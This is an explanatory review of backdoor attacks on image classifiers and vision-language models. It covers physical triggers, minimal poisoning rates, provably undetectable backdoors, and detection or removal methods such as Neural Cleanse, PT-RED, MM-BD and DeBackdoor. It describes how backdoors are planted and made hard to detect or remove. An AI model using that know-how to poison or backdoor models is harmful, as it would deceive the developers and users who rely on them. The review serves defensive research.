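Xiang and colleagues found that existing clean-label attacks, which alter pixels directly, were much less effective when the training images came from an image generator. They attribute this to a clean model's confidence in the correct label after the trigger is added. When this confidence is lower, the network relies more on the trigger during training. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the confidence averaged 0.33 for natural photographs and 0.45 for generated images, which fits the explanation. On a set of pet photographs, however, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, a difference that seems too small to explain much. Their own attack builds the trigger into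 the generation process and raised ASR by 46% on average.

### Triggers in the physical world

An attacker who triggers the backdoor by changing pixels needs access to the image between the camera and the classifier. A physical trigger such as sunglasses doesn't require this access, because anyone can wear them in front of the camera.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran the main experiment on physical triggers, reported in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one. The seven triggers were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They then adapted three existing face-recognition networks to recognise the volunteers, with triggered photographs making up a quarter of the training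 images, and repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target.

| Trigger | ASR, VGG16 network | ASR, DenseNet | ASR, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Tattoos (both) | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

A model without a backdoor scored about 10% by the same measure, as expected if photographs of the target person count as successes. Clean accuracy was nearly perfect for VGG16 with the six successful triggers, but it was 90–94% for several triggers on the other networks. It fell to 63% for DenseNet with the earrings trigger, so that model would probably have failed an acceptance test despite its 85% ASR.

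Wenger and colleagues suspected that earrings failed because of their position, since tattoos of about the same size worked well. When they edited the photographs to place the earrings on the face, the ASR was 99%. Moving other triggers off the face lowered the ASR from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the centre of the face, so a trigger at the edge has less influence on the result.

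Wenger and colleagues report that a successful attack required a high share of poisoned images, 15% to 25% of the training data, although the datasets were so small that 25% was only about 140 triggered photographs. They also tried a weaker attacker who supplied images of 10 of the 75 people, with triggers in a quarter of those images. The ASR was still 100% for the sunglasses and 98% for the bandana, but it fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape. An attacker doesn't necessarily need to photograph anyone, because models trained on pictures with sunglasses or a bandana added digitally also responded to the real objects.

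Physical triggers can be larger than detectors assume, and they often look like things that belong in the picture. Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small triggers, flagged 60% of the models with the dot-sticker backdoor but only 10% with sunglasses and none with the tattoos or bandana. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) makes the same criticism of later methods, which look for small local patches or noise spread across the image. Ordinary objects also cause a problem for the attacker, because other people wear them and could expose the backdoor by repeatedly setting it off by accident. Yao tested how often scarves and similar items did this with the bandana backdoor, and tried to reduce it with further training.

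Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, avoid accidental activation by using fluorescent ink that is invisible on a traffic sign until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. They assume the attacker trains the model and then publishes it. They attacked two networks that locate and classify signs and two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In 104 real photographs taken from five metres away, the attack worked at least 94% of the time on every model, whether the aim was to hide a sign, invent one or change a sign's meaning. The attack success rate fell sharply beyond 20 metres, when the sign became too small in the picture. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because a car acts on a sign only once it is close, but they did not test the attack on a moving car.

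Later work uses even more ordinary objects as triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug to attack networks that locate objects, and trains with mugs of different sizes, in different places and from different viewpoints, so that the attack doesn't depend on where the mug stands.

### How few poisoned images are enough

Early experiments used thousands of poisoned images. *The Eminence in Shadow* compares the lowest poisoning rates at which various attacks reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, and introduces a new attack called Eminence.

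| Attack | Lowest poisoning rate for 90% ASR | Equivalent on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 10% | 5,000 images |
| Patch, as in BadNets | 7% | 3,500 |
| Blended pattern | 7% | 3,500 |
| Label-consistent, an early clean-label attack | 0.40% | 200 |
| Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger | 0.05% | 25 |
| Eminence | 0.01% or less | 5 |

These minimums are rough. Elsewhere the same paper gives a range of 0.5% to 7% for a group of attacks that includes WaNet, which conflicts with the 10% in its comparison. The minimum also depends on the network, the strength of the trigger and the training settings.

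Eminence needs so few poisoned images because its trigger moves them away from ordinary training images. Inside a trained network, images of the same class form a dense cluster, with few images between clusters. The attacker uses a stand-in network to find a faint pattern that moves images of every class into one of these sparse regions. Few ordinary training images there counteract the poisoned ones, so a handful of poisoned images can determine the label for the whole region. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, ASR on three convolutional networks ranged from 94% to 100%. The next best attack, Narcissus, reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at that rate.

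The attacker also needs a stand-in dataset to design the trigger. When this dataset was 5% as large as the victim's training set, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 90% to 92.5%. Raising ASR above 99% took a dataset 15% to 20% as large. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who poisons five images may therefore need several thousand more to design the trigger. The trigger pattern also can't be too faint, since ASR was modest when the pattern made up only 5% of the blended image and approached 100% at 20%.

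Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study this trade-off between the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker alters and α the strength of the trigger. Their simplest model can only adjust how much weight it gives to fixed features. Training gives the trigger a weight proportional to πα, and a triggered image multiplies this by α again, so the effect of the attack grows as πα². Their other model can also learn a new feature that responds to the square of the trigger's strength. Its effect grows as πα⁴. Keeping the effect constant gives

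$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(fixed features)} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(learned features)}$$

If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many images, the trigger has to be ten times stronger in the first case but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. Neural networks are easier to attack because they learn their features. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by the order of π², which is close to zero when π is small.

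Seddik and Seddik checked the formulas on two-class problems such as ship against bird. For handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, ASR was 97% with a learned feature and 15% without. Most of these tests used artificial data with the same averages and correlations as the real images. They also trained an ordinary network with and without feature learning, and a weaker trigger was again enough when the network could learn features.

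In principle, one poisoned image can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves this for linear classifiers and ReLU neural networks, without assuming that the attacker has seen the individual clean training examples. The proof doesn't require the poisoned example to look normal, so a simple search for outliers might find it.

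Sun and colleagues found that ASR fell considerably as they reduced the number of poisoned images, especially for blended patterns. Standard attacks also became less effective when the attacker could poison images from only some classes, as would happen if the victim collected data from several sources. They attribute this to the network learning to use the trigger together with the normal features of the poisoned images, which makes the trigger alone less reliable on other kinds of image. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), several image triggers performed poorly on a vision-language model at a 1% poisoning rate but became consistently effective at about 5%.

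### Larger images and vision transformers

Most of the results so far come from small images and convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into tiles and calculates how strongly each tile should influence the others. *The Eminence in Shadow* includes three vision transformers and also tests TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attacker poisons ten of these images.

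When the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had similar data, ASR on the transformers was between 94% and 100%. When the attacker designed the trigger using a convolutional network and different data, the lowest ASR was 87%, for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On TinyImageNet, ASR was at least 90% in every test.

Most of the paper's results support its description of the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, but those for convolutional networks on TinyImageNet do not. These networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points, while the transformers lost at most 1.5. Ten images in 100,000 seem too few to cause such a large drop, so some of it may come from differences in training between the honest and backdoored models. A user who knew what accuracy to expect would still notice a fall of seven points.

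Attacks also work on newer architectures. *BadViM* (2025) tests one on Vision Mamba, an alternative to transformers that processes the image as a sequence, using CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It reports a higher ASR than three earlier attacks, though at a poisoning rate of 10%. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), defences that work well on convolutional networks are significantly less effective on vision transformers.

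### From the laboratory to real attacks

A researcher can easily produce a classifier with a high ASR and nearly normal accuracy. Different groups have done so since 2017 with many triggers and several kinds of network, and the attacker often needs only to alter some training images. The most extreme results deserve more caution because researchers choose the dataset, trigger and training settings, and can try again if an attack fails. Gu and colleagues, for instance, had to adjust the training settings in some of their digit attacks. An attacker who plants five images in someone else's dataset gets one attempt and may never learn whether the victim used them.

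These experiments also don't measure how common backdoors are. An ASR of 99% means that the trigger works 99% of the time on a model that has a backdoor, and in every experiment above the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves. Estimating how many downloaded classifiers contain one would require evidence from models and datasets in actual use, including evidence on whether attackers can get poisoned images into large web collections.

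## What theory says clean samples can and cannot reveal

If a backdoored classifier and one without a backdoor give the same label to every clean image, no number of clean test images can distinguish them.

The defender's position improves a little if the trigger sometimes turns up by accident, as a scarf or a mug might. If a share p of ordinary images contains the trigger, the probability that n randomly chosen images include at least one of them is

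$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a trigger that occurs naturally in one image in 10,000, this gives:

| Clean images | Chance that at least one contains the trigger |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 2,500 | 22% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A defender who has such an image may still miss it. Even without a backdoor, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.65% accuracy misclassifies about 159 of 2,500 images, so one more error would not stand out.

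A defender who can read a network's weights has more information than one who sees only its output labels. If two networks of the same design classify triggered images differently, their weights must differ somewhere, but it is harder to know whether anyone can recognise that difference as a backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, put this question in precise terms. They compare an honest training procedure with a malicious one, which returns a classifier together with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change any input slightly and so flip its label. (Their classifiers choose between two classes.) Let f be a classifier from the honest procedure, f̃ one from the malicious procedure, and G any test that outputs 1 when it classes a model as backdoored. The test's advantage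 is

$$\text{Adv}(G)=\big|\Pr[G(\tilde f)=1]-\Pr[G(f)=1]\big|$$

The advantage is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for random guessing. The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test approaches zero as the problem grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved one theorem for black-box defenders and two for white-box defenders, who in this setting have the training data as well as every weight.

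| Defender's access | Classifiers covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Finding a large hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph is hard |

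The black-box proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier and takes over only when the input contains a valid signature. To find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree, a defender would have to forge a signature, so trigger reconstruction and every other efficient search fail, even if the defender can read the weights. But someone who reads the weights can easily discover the signature check itself, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

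The attacker hides the backdoor from a white-box defender by putting it in the random numbers that training starts from. The result covers models whose first layer has random weights that training never adjusts. An honest trainer draws these weights from a normal distribution, while the attacker uses a distribution that looks the same but has a faint regularity along a secret direction. Moving an input a short way in that direction changes the first-layer features enough to flip the label. An efficient test that could tell the two distributions apart would also solve a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The attacker can otherwise follow the prescribed training procedure, on data chosen by the client.

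The obstacle for this defender is the amount of computation detection would take. More clean images would not help, because the defender already has the whole training set.

The white-box backdoors also have weaknesses. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can work out the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the attacker's. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives the attacker little advantage over other people.

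Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect, because the honest and backdoored weights have almost the same distribution. It works in deep networks if the first layer is random and frozen and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Unlike the backdoors described so far, it lets the attacker change an image a great deal while barely changing the network's output. This could hide a change from the system, but it does not make the network classify a frog as a truck.

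### A proof for trained image classifiers

In an ordinary image classifier, training adjusts every layer, so the weights don't follow a known random distribution that a proof could start from. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tried to overcome this problem for classifiers that end in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives all the previous layer's outputs. Many convolutional networks and vision transformers have this form. The attacker takes an honestly trained classifier and changes some of the weights in its last layers by adding random noise and a weak signal along a secret direction. A faint trigger pattern, which changes each pixel by at most 24 on a scale of 255, activates the signal and leads the classifier to output the target label.

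The proof rests on a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection. Given a set of random vectors with d coordinates each, the task is to decide which of two distributions they came from:

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta vv^{\top})$$

Sparse PCA detection is the task of telling two kinds of d-dimensional random data apart. The first is pure noise. The second has slightly more variance, by an amount θ, along a secret direction v with at most about √d non-zero coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell them apart when θ is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues prove that any efficient test that could distinguish the backdoored classifier from a copy with only the noise added could also solve sparse PCA detection. This result applies even when the defender can read every weight and use as many clean images as they want.

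The comparison with a noisy copy is the most disputed part. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the copy's weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the copy behaves like the honest original, so a detector that rejected it would raise a false alarm. In their experiments, the copy and the original gave the same label to between 97.2% and almost 100% of images. Their argument settles the matter if a detector only has to classify behaviour. A cautious user might still reject any model that showed signs of added noise, since an honest supplier has little reason to add it. The theorem does not rule out such a test.

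The theorem also shows only that the advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider. It gives no figure for a network of any particular size, and the experiments suggest that real networks can be some way from that limit. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with only the noise kept its accuracy of 86.8%, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and a defender who knew what accuracy to expect would usually notice that drop with 500 clean images, though not with ten. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points, which would be hard to establish even with all 10,000 test images. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12.

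Eggen and colleagues attack the same two kinds of network by strengthening directions that the network has already learned, and they conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. Neither paper proves that a backdoored ResNet is indistinguishable from a normally trained one.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could remove their backdoor. The defender retrained the fully connected layers for 20 passes through a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set, or about 500 images for CIFAR-10. The other two datasets were SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

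| Dataset | Network | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 99.5% | above 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 99.6% | above 99% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 75.0% | 4.9% |
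| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The proof concerns detection, so it doesn't predict any of these results, which vary too much for a defender to rely on. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the backdoor is gone. In the small CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, close to the backdoor-free model's 80.2%, but the backdoor still worked almost every time.

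One reason fine-tuning can fail is that it changes the weights too little. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive a lower bound on the weight change needed to alter a prediction. Applied to a triggered image, let γ be the target label's lead over the next-highest score, and let L limit how quickly the scores can change as the weights change. Any change Δθ that gives the image a different label must satisfy

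$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Gentle fine-tuning therefore cannot remove a backdoor whose lead is large enough, and a defender without the trigger cannot measure that lead. Evans and Tanner use the bound to study backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the model, so even triggered images would not expose them before compression.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives identical outputs but whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. This holds whatever images the defender uses, so a signature-based backdoor could survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning. However, the defender would notice that training had no effect and would have good reason to distrust the model. The paper leaves open whether white-box undetectable backdoors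 can also resist fine-tuning.

### Removal without detection

Training a replacement model removes a backdoor without detecting it, so a proof that detection is impossible does not by itself rule out removal. For a defender with few images, the important question is whether removal can require fewer clean images than training a new model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results.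 The user never enters x and y together, so it doesn't matter if the program gets x + y wrong. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common result makes errors rare.

To apply this to classifiers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a secure mitigator, a procedure that can query the suspect model and draw random labelled samples. For every suspect model with an error of at most ε₀, it has to meet two conditions:

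- Its output must have an error of at most ε₁.
- The distribution of its output must be nearly the same whichever suspect model it started from.

The second condition means the attacker's choices have almost no effect on the result. The procedure produces a whole new model in some versions and only the label for one input in others. The theorems require the correct labels to follow a simple mathematical rule.

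| Rule behind the correct labels | Clean samples needed | Queries to the suspect model | Accuracy required of the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear in n numbers | None | Independent of n | On most inputs, an error 20n times smaller than the final tolerance |
| Nearly a polynomial of degree d | None | Proportional to d, independent of n | An error smaller by a factor of order (nd²)^d |
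| Nearly a "Fourier-heavy" function | About 1/τ²(ε₁ − ε₀), times a factor for reliability | Polynomial in n and 1/τ | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² |

In the linear case, the defender wants a trustworthy output for an input x\*, which the attacker may have chosen. They pick two random points on a straight line with x\*, each typical on its own. The suspect model is probably accurate at both, so the defender extrapolates linearly from its two outputs to x\*. They repeat this with other points and take the median of the results. Learning the linear rule from scratch would take a number of samples at least proportional to n.

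The Fourier-heavy case concerns functions of n yes-or-no inputs, coded as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products like x₁x₃x₇, and it is τ-heavy if every non-zero weight is at least τ in absolute value. A sufficiently accurate suspect model must contain the same heavy products as the correct rule. The defender finds these products by querying the model, keeps only the list of them, and estimates their weights from clean samples. The attacker could not have changed the list without making the model less accurate than the defence requires.

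These conditions are far from those of an image classifier. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so in the linear case the suspect model's error would have to be 61,440 times smaller than the final tolerance. In the Fourier case, even the rule "yes only if both of these two inputs are yes" has τ = 1/2, so the version of the theorem for two-class labels requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which means an accuracy of at least about 99.8%. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible values. Images drawn this way look like static, and a classifier's accuracy on photographs gives no guarantee about its answers on static.

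Even a defence described as needing no clean samples requires the defender to know that the suspect model is accurate. Checking an error rate of ε₀ takes on the order of 1/ε₀² samples, which is about 400 images for an error of 5%.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that some assumption about the labels is necessary. If the correct labels follow no pattern, any mitigator that uses k samples and q queries is no better than a learner with a number of samples proportional to k + q. Photographs have a great deal of structure, which is why networks can learn to classify them, but that structure doesn't meet the assumptions of any of these theorems.

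Smoothing, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed in 2022, comes closer to covering ordinary classifiers. The user adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's outputs. If the trigger changes the image by much less than the noise does, the triggered image and its original get nearly the same output. Smoothing needs no clean images, but an attacker who expects it can use a larger trigger, and a sticky note on a stop sign is already a large change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every input near a chosen image, so that averaging them returns the wrong label.

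### Recognising a triggered image

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a triggered image when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest two-class function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a single input x\*, from that distribution.
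3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\* and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

The result depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. If the VC dimension is d and the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

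$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and can do no better than guess if ε is too large.

The winning strategy uses the calculation at the start of this section, which here favours the defender. For ε = 1/10,000, the defender takes 2,000 random images, labels them with the suspect model, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious image. There is about an 82% chance that the 2,000 images include none of the inputs that the attacker altered, so the backdoor usually doesn't affect the prediction. The defender repeats this with new images, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect model.

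The images don't need trusted labels, but the strategy uses a great many images. One of the proofs uses about 600 votes for a failure rate of a few per cent, which would bring the total to 1.2 million images, though the proof isn't optimised to keep this number small. The guarantee also weakens quickly for richer classes of classifiers. Even two-class linear classifiers on 3,072 numbers have a VC dimension of 3,073, which is too large for the proof to give any guarantee at ε = 1/10,000, and deep networks can have much larger VC dimensions.

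The random choice of trigger also matters because, as Christiano and colleagues explain, an attacker free to choose x\* could insert an undetectable backdoor too easily. In the image attacks described earlier, the attacker did choose the trigger, and one white square worked on thousands of pictures.

Whether a defender with limited computing power can detect a backdoor depends on the kind of function. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender needs no examples at all. They follow the suspicious input down the tree and flag it if it ends on an unusually deep branch, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be on a branch that very few inputs reach. For general circuits of moderate size, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions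 exist and if programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that two versions with the same behaviour look alike. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists even for shallow circuits.

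## Experiments in detecting a backdoored model from few images

The proofs of undetectability concern specially built backdoors. A detector might still find the simpler ones that attackers plant by poisoning a training set. Many detectors look for backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger.

### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced trigger reconstruction, treating a backdoor as a shortcut to the target label. Getting a model to classify pictures of frogs, ships and cats as "truck" normally takes a large change to each picture, but in a backdoored model a small white square is enough. A defender who doesn't know the target label can therefore try every label and look for one that requires an unusually small change.

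For each label t, the search adjusts a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. The search solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\,x+m\,p)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where X is the set of clean images and f gives the classifier's scores. The loss ℓ is low when the altered image gets label t. The second term adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that more than 99% of the images end up with label t.

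This gives one mask size s for each label. The defender takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. The anomaly index of label t is

$$\frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

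Here is an example with invented mask sizes for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Label | airplane | automobile | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size (invented) | 88 | 95 | 72 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 90 | 100 | 92 | 12 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 9 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 74 |

The median mask size is 86 and the MAD is 7, so "truck" has an index of 74 / (1.4826 × 7), or 7.1. No other label exceeds 1.4. The rule is quite sensitive, because it would flag "truck" at any size below about 65, only a quarter smaller than the median.

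Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, along with a backdoor-free version of each. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every backdoor-free one. In the traffic-sign model, the reconstructed mask had a size of 14.7, close to the real trigger's 16, and was in the correct corner. In a face model whose trigger had a size of 3,481, the search found a different pattern that set off the same backdoor, with a mask size of only 311 and in another part of the picture.

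They also looked for attacks that would defeat the method. On traffic signs, it missed white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because the target label's mask was as large as the others. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, since the small masks no longer stood out. The backdoor that adds one to every digit is an extreme case, because every label is a target. When several triggers led to the same label, one run found only one of them.

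### Why the search needs enough clean images

The reconstructed pattern has to work on images in general, but the search can test it only on the available images. For a CIFAR-10 image, the mask and pattern contain 4,096 adjustable numbers. With one clean image per class, the search has to change the labels of only nine images, and many small patterns may do that without working on other images.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* draws on an earlier finding that changing the label of one adversarial example takes a much smaller alteration than changing the labels of a whole class with the same pattern. The masks for ordinary labels should therefore get smaller as the number of clean images falls. The target label's mask can't shrink as much because the trigger is already small. In the invented example, "truck" would no longer stand out if the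 other masks fell from about 86 to about 15.

The total number of images can matter more than the number per class, because Neural Cleanse uses images from every class except the one it is testing. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran it first on the training images and then on half of each test set, and both times it separated all the backdoored models from the backdoor-free ones. For one face model, half the test set was 325 pictures of 65 people, or about five each. With five images per class, a ten-class problem would have only 50 images in total.

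More images don't help if the trigger is large or differs from image to image, since either breaks the method's assumptions.

### Detection with 5 to 100 images per class

The 2019 study of detection without the training set introduced a method that later papers call PT-RED. It tests each pair of source and target classes separately, which means 90 pairs for CIFAR-10. For each pair, it finds the smallest pattern that, when added to the source-class images without a mask, makes the classifier assign at least 80% of them to the target class.

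A statistical test then checks whether the smallest of the 90 patterns is suspiciously small. It estimates the normal range from the 81 largest patterns, leaving out the nine smallest because a backdoor can affect all nine pairs that share its target. Estimating the range from all 90 patterns instead reduced detection rates from 92–100% to 44–52%.

The experiments involved training four groups of 25 classifiers and giving both detectors 100 clean images per class. The Neural Cleanse results are for its standard settings.

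| Group of 25 classifiers | Flagged by PT-RED | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four altered pixels, trigger trained on one class | 92% | 36% |
| Faint image-wide pattern, trained on one class | 92% | 16% |
| Faint image-wide pattern, trained on nine classes | 100% | 100% |
| No backdoor | 0% | 16% |

Neural Cleanse did badly when the attacker put the trigger only on images of automobiles, because it looks for a pattern that works on every class. For the backdoored groups, the table counts only detections that also identified the correct target (and, for PT-RED, the correct source).

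*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* then tests the four-pixel attack with clean sets of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 images per class. It reports that detection accuracy rose with the number of images, passed 80% at ten per class and levelled off above 25. Ten per class is 100 images in total, far fewer than most removal methods use.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. It covers one attack and 25 models, so a rate near 80% has a standard error of about eight points. All 25 models had backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how often ten images per class would cause false alarms. It also doesn't test fewer than five images per class. With only one, PT-RED would be looking for an adversarial example of a single image, so it could no longer rely on the difference between one image and a whole class.

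### MM-BD uses no clean images

MM-BD, by Wang and colleagues, uses a side effect of poisoning to detect backdoors without any images. Ordinary objects such as trucks vary in shape, colour and angle, but a trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, and this raises the target label's score and lowers the others.

A linear classifier shows why. Suppose training makes the correct label's score exceed every other score by at least τ. For a clean image x from class s, this means (w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ, where w_s and w_t are the weights for the two labels. After the attacker adds the trigger v and changes the label to t, training also requires (w_t − w_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ. Adding the two inequalities gives

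$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\ \ge\ 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the old label and then supply enough for the new one.

To look for this effect, MM-BD takes each label c and searches all possible images for the one that gives it the greatest lead over its nearest rival:

$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

where g_c is the score for label c. The search starts from 30 images of random noise, adjusts their pixels step by step and keeps the largest lead it finds. It requires access to the network's weights, and the resulting image need not look like anything. MM-BD then sets aside the largest of the K leads, fits a distribution H₀ to the rest, and calculates

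$$\text{p-value}=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The test flags the model if the p-value is below 0.05. The exponent is there because the largest of several values will often look extreme. On CIFAR-10, a lead at the 99th percentile of H₀ gives a p-value of 0.086, which is too high to flag the model.

Wang and colleagues trained 30 CIFAR-10 models for each of ten attacks. MM-BD detected 91% of them on average, ranging from 77% to 100% depending on the attack. It took about 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

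Weak backdoors were harder to find. MM-BD detected only one of ten models with a clean-label backdoor that had an ASR of 11%, but all ten when heavier poisoning raised the ASR to 94%. It also needs some labels without backdoors for comparison, so its standard test doesn't work when every label is a target.

### DeBackdoor searches known kinds of trigger

DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, is for developers who can run a supplier's model but cannot see its weights. Without the weights, they cannot calculate which small change to a trigger would help most, so the method relies on trial and error.

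The defender first chooses a template for one general kind of trigger. A patch template, for example, leaves the position, size, shape and colours open. For each label, the search then works as follows:

1. Create a random trigger that fits the template.
2. Change it slightly, for instance by moving the patch or altering a pixel.
3. Put both versions on the clean images and compare how well they work.
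4. Keep the new version if it works better. Sometimes keep a worse one, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 10,000 times.

Ordinary ASR is a poor guide for this search because a small improvement to the trigger often changes no labels. Popovic and colleagues use a smoothed version instead:

$$\text{cASR}=\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\delta_i}}$$

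Here b is the number of clean images, δᵢ is the target label's lead over the next-highest score on image i, and λ controls the smoothing. The measure rises as the target label gets closer to having the highest score. The standard rule flags a model if the search finds a trigger with a smoothed ASR above 95%. It checks each label separately, so it can also handle attacks with many targets.

In these experiments, 32 clean images were enough, or about three per class on CIFAR-10. A template probably helps because it limits how closely the search can fit accidental details of those images. Ten images would be riskier because a pattern that works on 80% of pictures has an 11% chance of working on all ten, and the search tries thousands of patterns.

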